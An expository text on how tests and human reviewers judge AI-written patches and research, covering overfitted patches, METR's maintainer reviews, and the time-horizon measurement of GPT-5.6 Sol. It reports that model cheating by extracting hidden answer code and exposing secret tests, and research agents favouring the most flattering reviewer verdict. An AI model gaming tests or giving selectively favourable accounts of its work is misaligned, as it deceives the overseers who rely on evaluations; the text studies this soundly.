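Developers also use tests while an AI system is still working on a patch. A newly reported problem usually has no tests yet, so some systems generate them and revise the patch until it passes. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on 449 tasks. The benchmark's hidden tests, which can also miss errors, were then used to estimate how many of the passing patches were correct.

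| Model | Stage | Pass the generated tests | Also pass the hidden tests | Fail the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patch | 229 | 179 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | First patch | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 127 | 71 |

With each model, revision produced 22 more patches that passed the tests, but only 8 or 9 more correct ones. As in the example of retrying until a summary passes, there were more correct answers, but a pass became less trustworthy. The share of all tasks where the patch passed but was wrong rose from 11.1 to 14.3 per cent for Claude and from 12.9 to 15.8 per cent for GPT-4o.

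A program can also pass because of a fault in the software that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues mention an early experiment in which programs repaired the PHP interpreter, which runs PHP code. The repaired interpreter then helped judge its own tests.

### Patches that project maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, read patches as well as relying on tests. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote the patches, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for the strictness of their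 reviews.

The adjustment is based on 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers were not told which patches were human-written, and they accepted only 68 per cent of those. METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent would score 50. Before the adjustment, the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68 assumes they were as harsh on good AI patches as on good human ones, but they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

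The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were badly written by the project's standards. The third reason concerns code quality, which is a different target property from correctness. A badly written patch can still fully solve the reported problem, and in that case the passing test result is correct. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches did not solve the problem. More of the faults in Claude Opus 4's patches were only in code quality.

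METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one problem. That share is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. METR checked failed patches, most of which are probably wrong, whereas OpenAI looked for unfair tests among problems that a strong model could not reliably solve. METR also did not choose its 31 patches at random.

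The review conditions differed somewhat from normal work. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

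### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's measured ability can differ by a large factor depending on whether tests or reviewers judge its work. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. It gives the model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when tests judged success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both values are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very long or very short.

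A more serious problem arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

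The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated:

| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

None of the three rules shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to work out the answer. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having noticed the cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as a success.

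METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, with the model finding the weaknesses in the tests. More tests of the same kind would not help much if the model can read them.

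### Research projects judged by the original researchers

For some work, nobody can write tests that would show whether it is any good, so there are no hidden tests to steal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and money for computing.

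The agents completed all the engineering, which included repairing crashing servers, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result. The only technical fault they could not overcome was a bug in the software that controlled them, which the researchers fixed. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and prose that was hard to understand. In the second project, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, argued that no such method could work. Good research of this kind needs code that runs and results that can be reproduced, but these do not show that the experiments were worth running. Both papers also exceeded the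 conference's nine-page limit, a necessary condition that a program could easily have checked.

The agents could consult AI reviewers as they worked. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. They gave most weight to the most favourable test, but when every test is a necessary condition, the least favourable result should decide. The reviewing program's record is weak evidence of its accuracy, because both papers were bad and a program that rejects everything would have done equally well.

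Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews and survey responses so others can check their interpretation.

### How often, how and why

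Observing tests in use shows how often passing work is wrong and what is wrong with it, but seldom why. Yu and colleagues suggest that AI systems write patches that satisfy the tests and little else because developers reward them for passing tests during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that this can happen in an experiment where training on two simple tests made wrong programs more convincing. But the rejected patches came from 30 systems, and nobody compared versions of the same system with and without such training. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which novice human programmers wrote patches that overfitted the tests in a similar way, so training with a reward is not the only possible cause.

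The cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is similarly uncertain. METR believes that how often a model cheats depends on the wording of the tasks and the instructions around them, as well as on the model's own tendencies. To separate these influences, someone would have to run several models, each with the same set of varied instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different control software, and found many of the same faults, such as experiments too small to support a conclusion. This makes it less likely that the first model or its software caused them, but it does not identify the cause. Some of the researchers think that the agents lacked creativity, and others that they became stuck on their first idea. The experiment also did not give the agents the option of reporting that they had no worthwhile result, which may have pushed them towards writing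 up a negative one.
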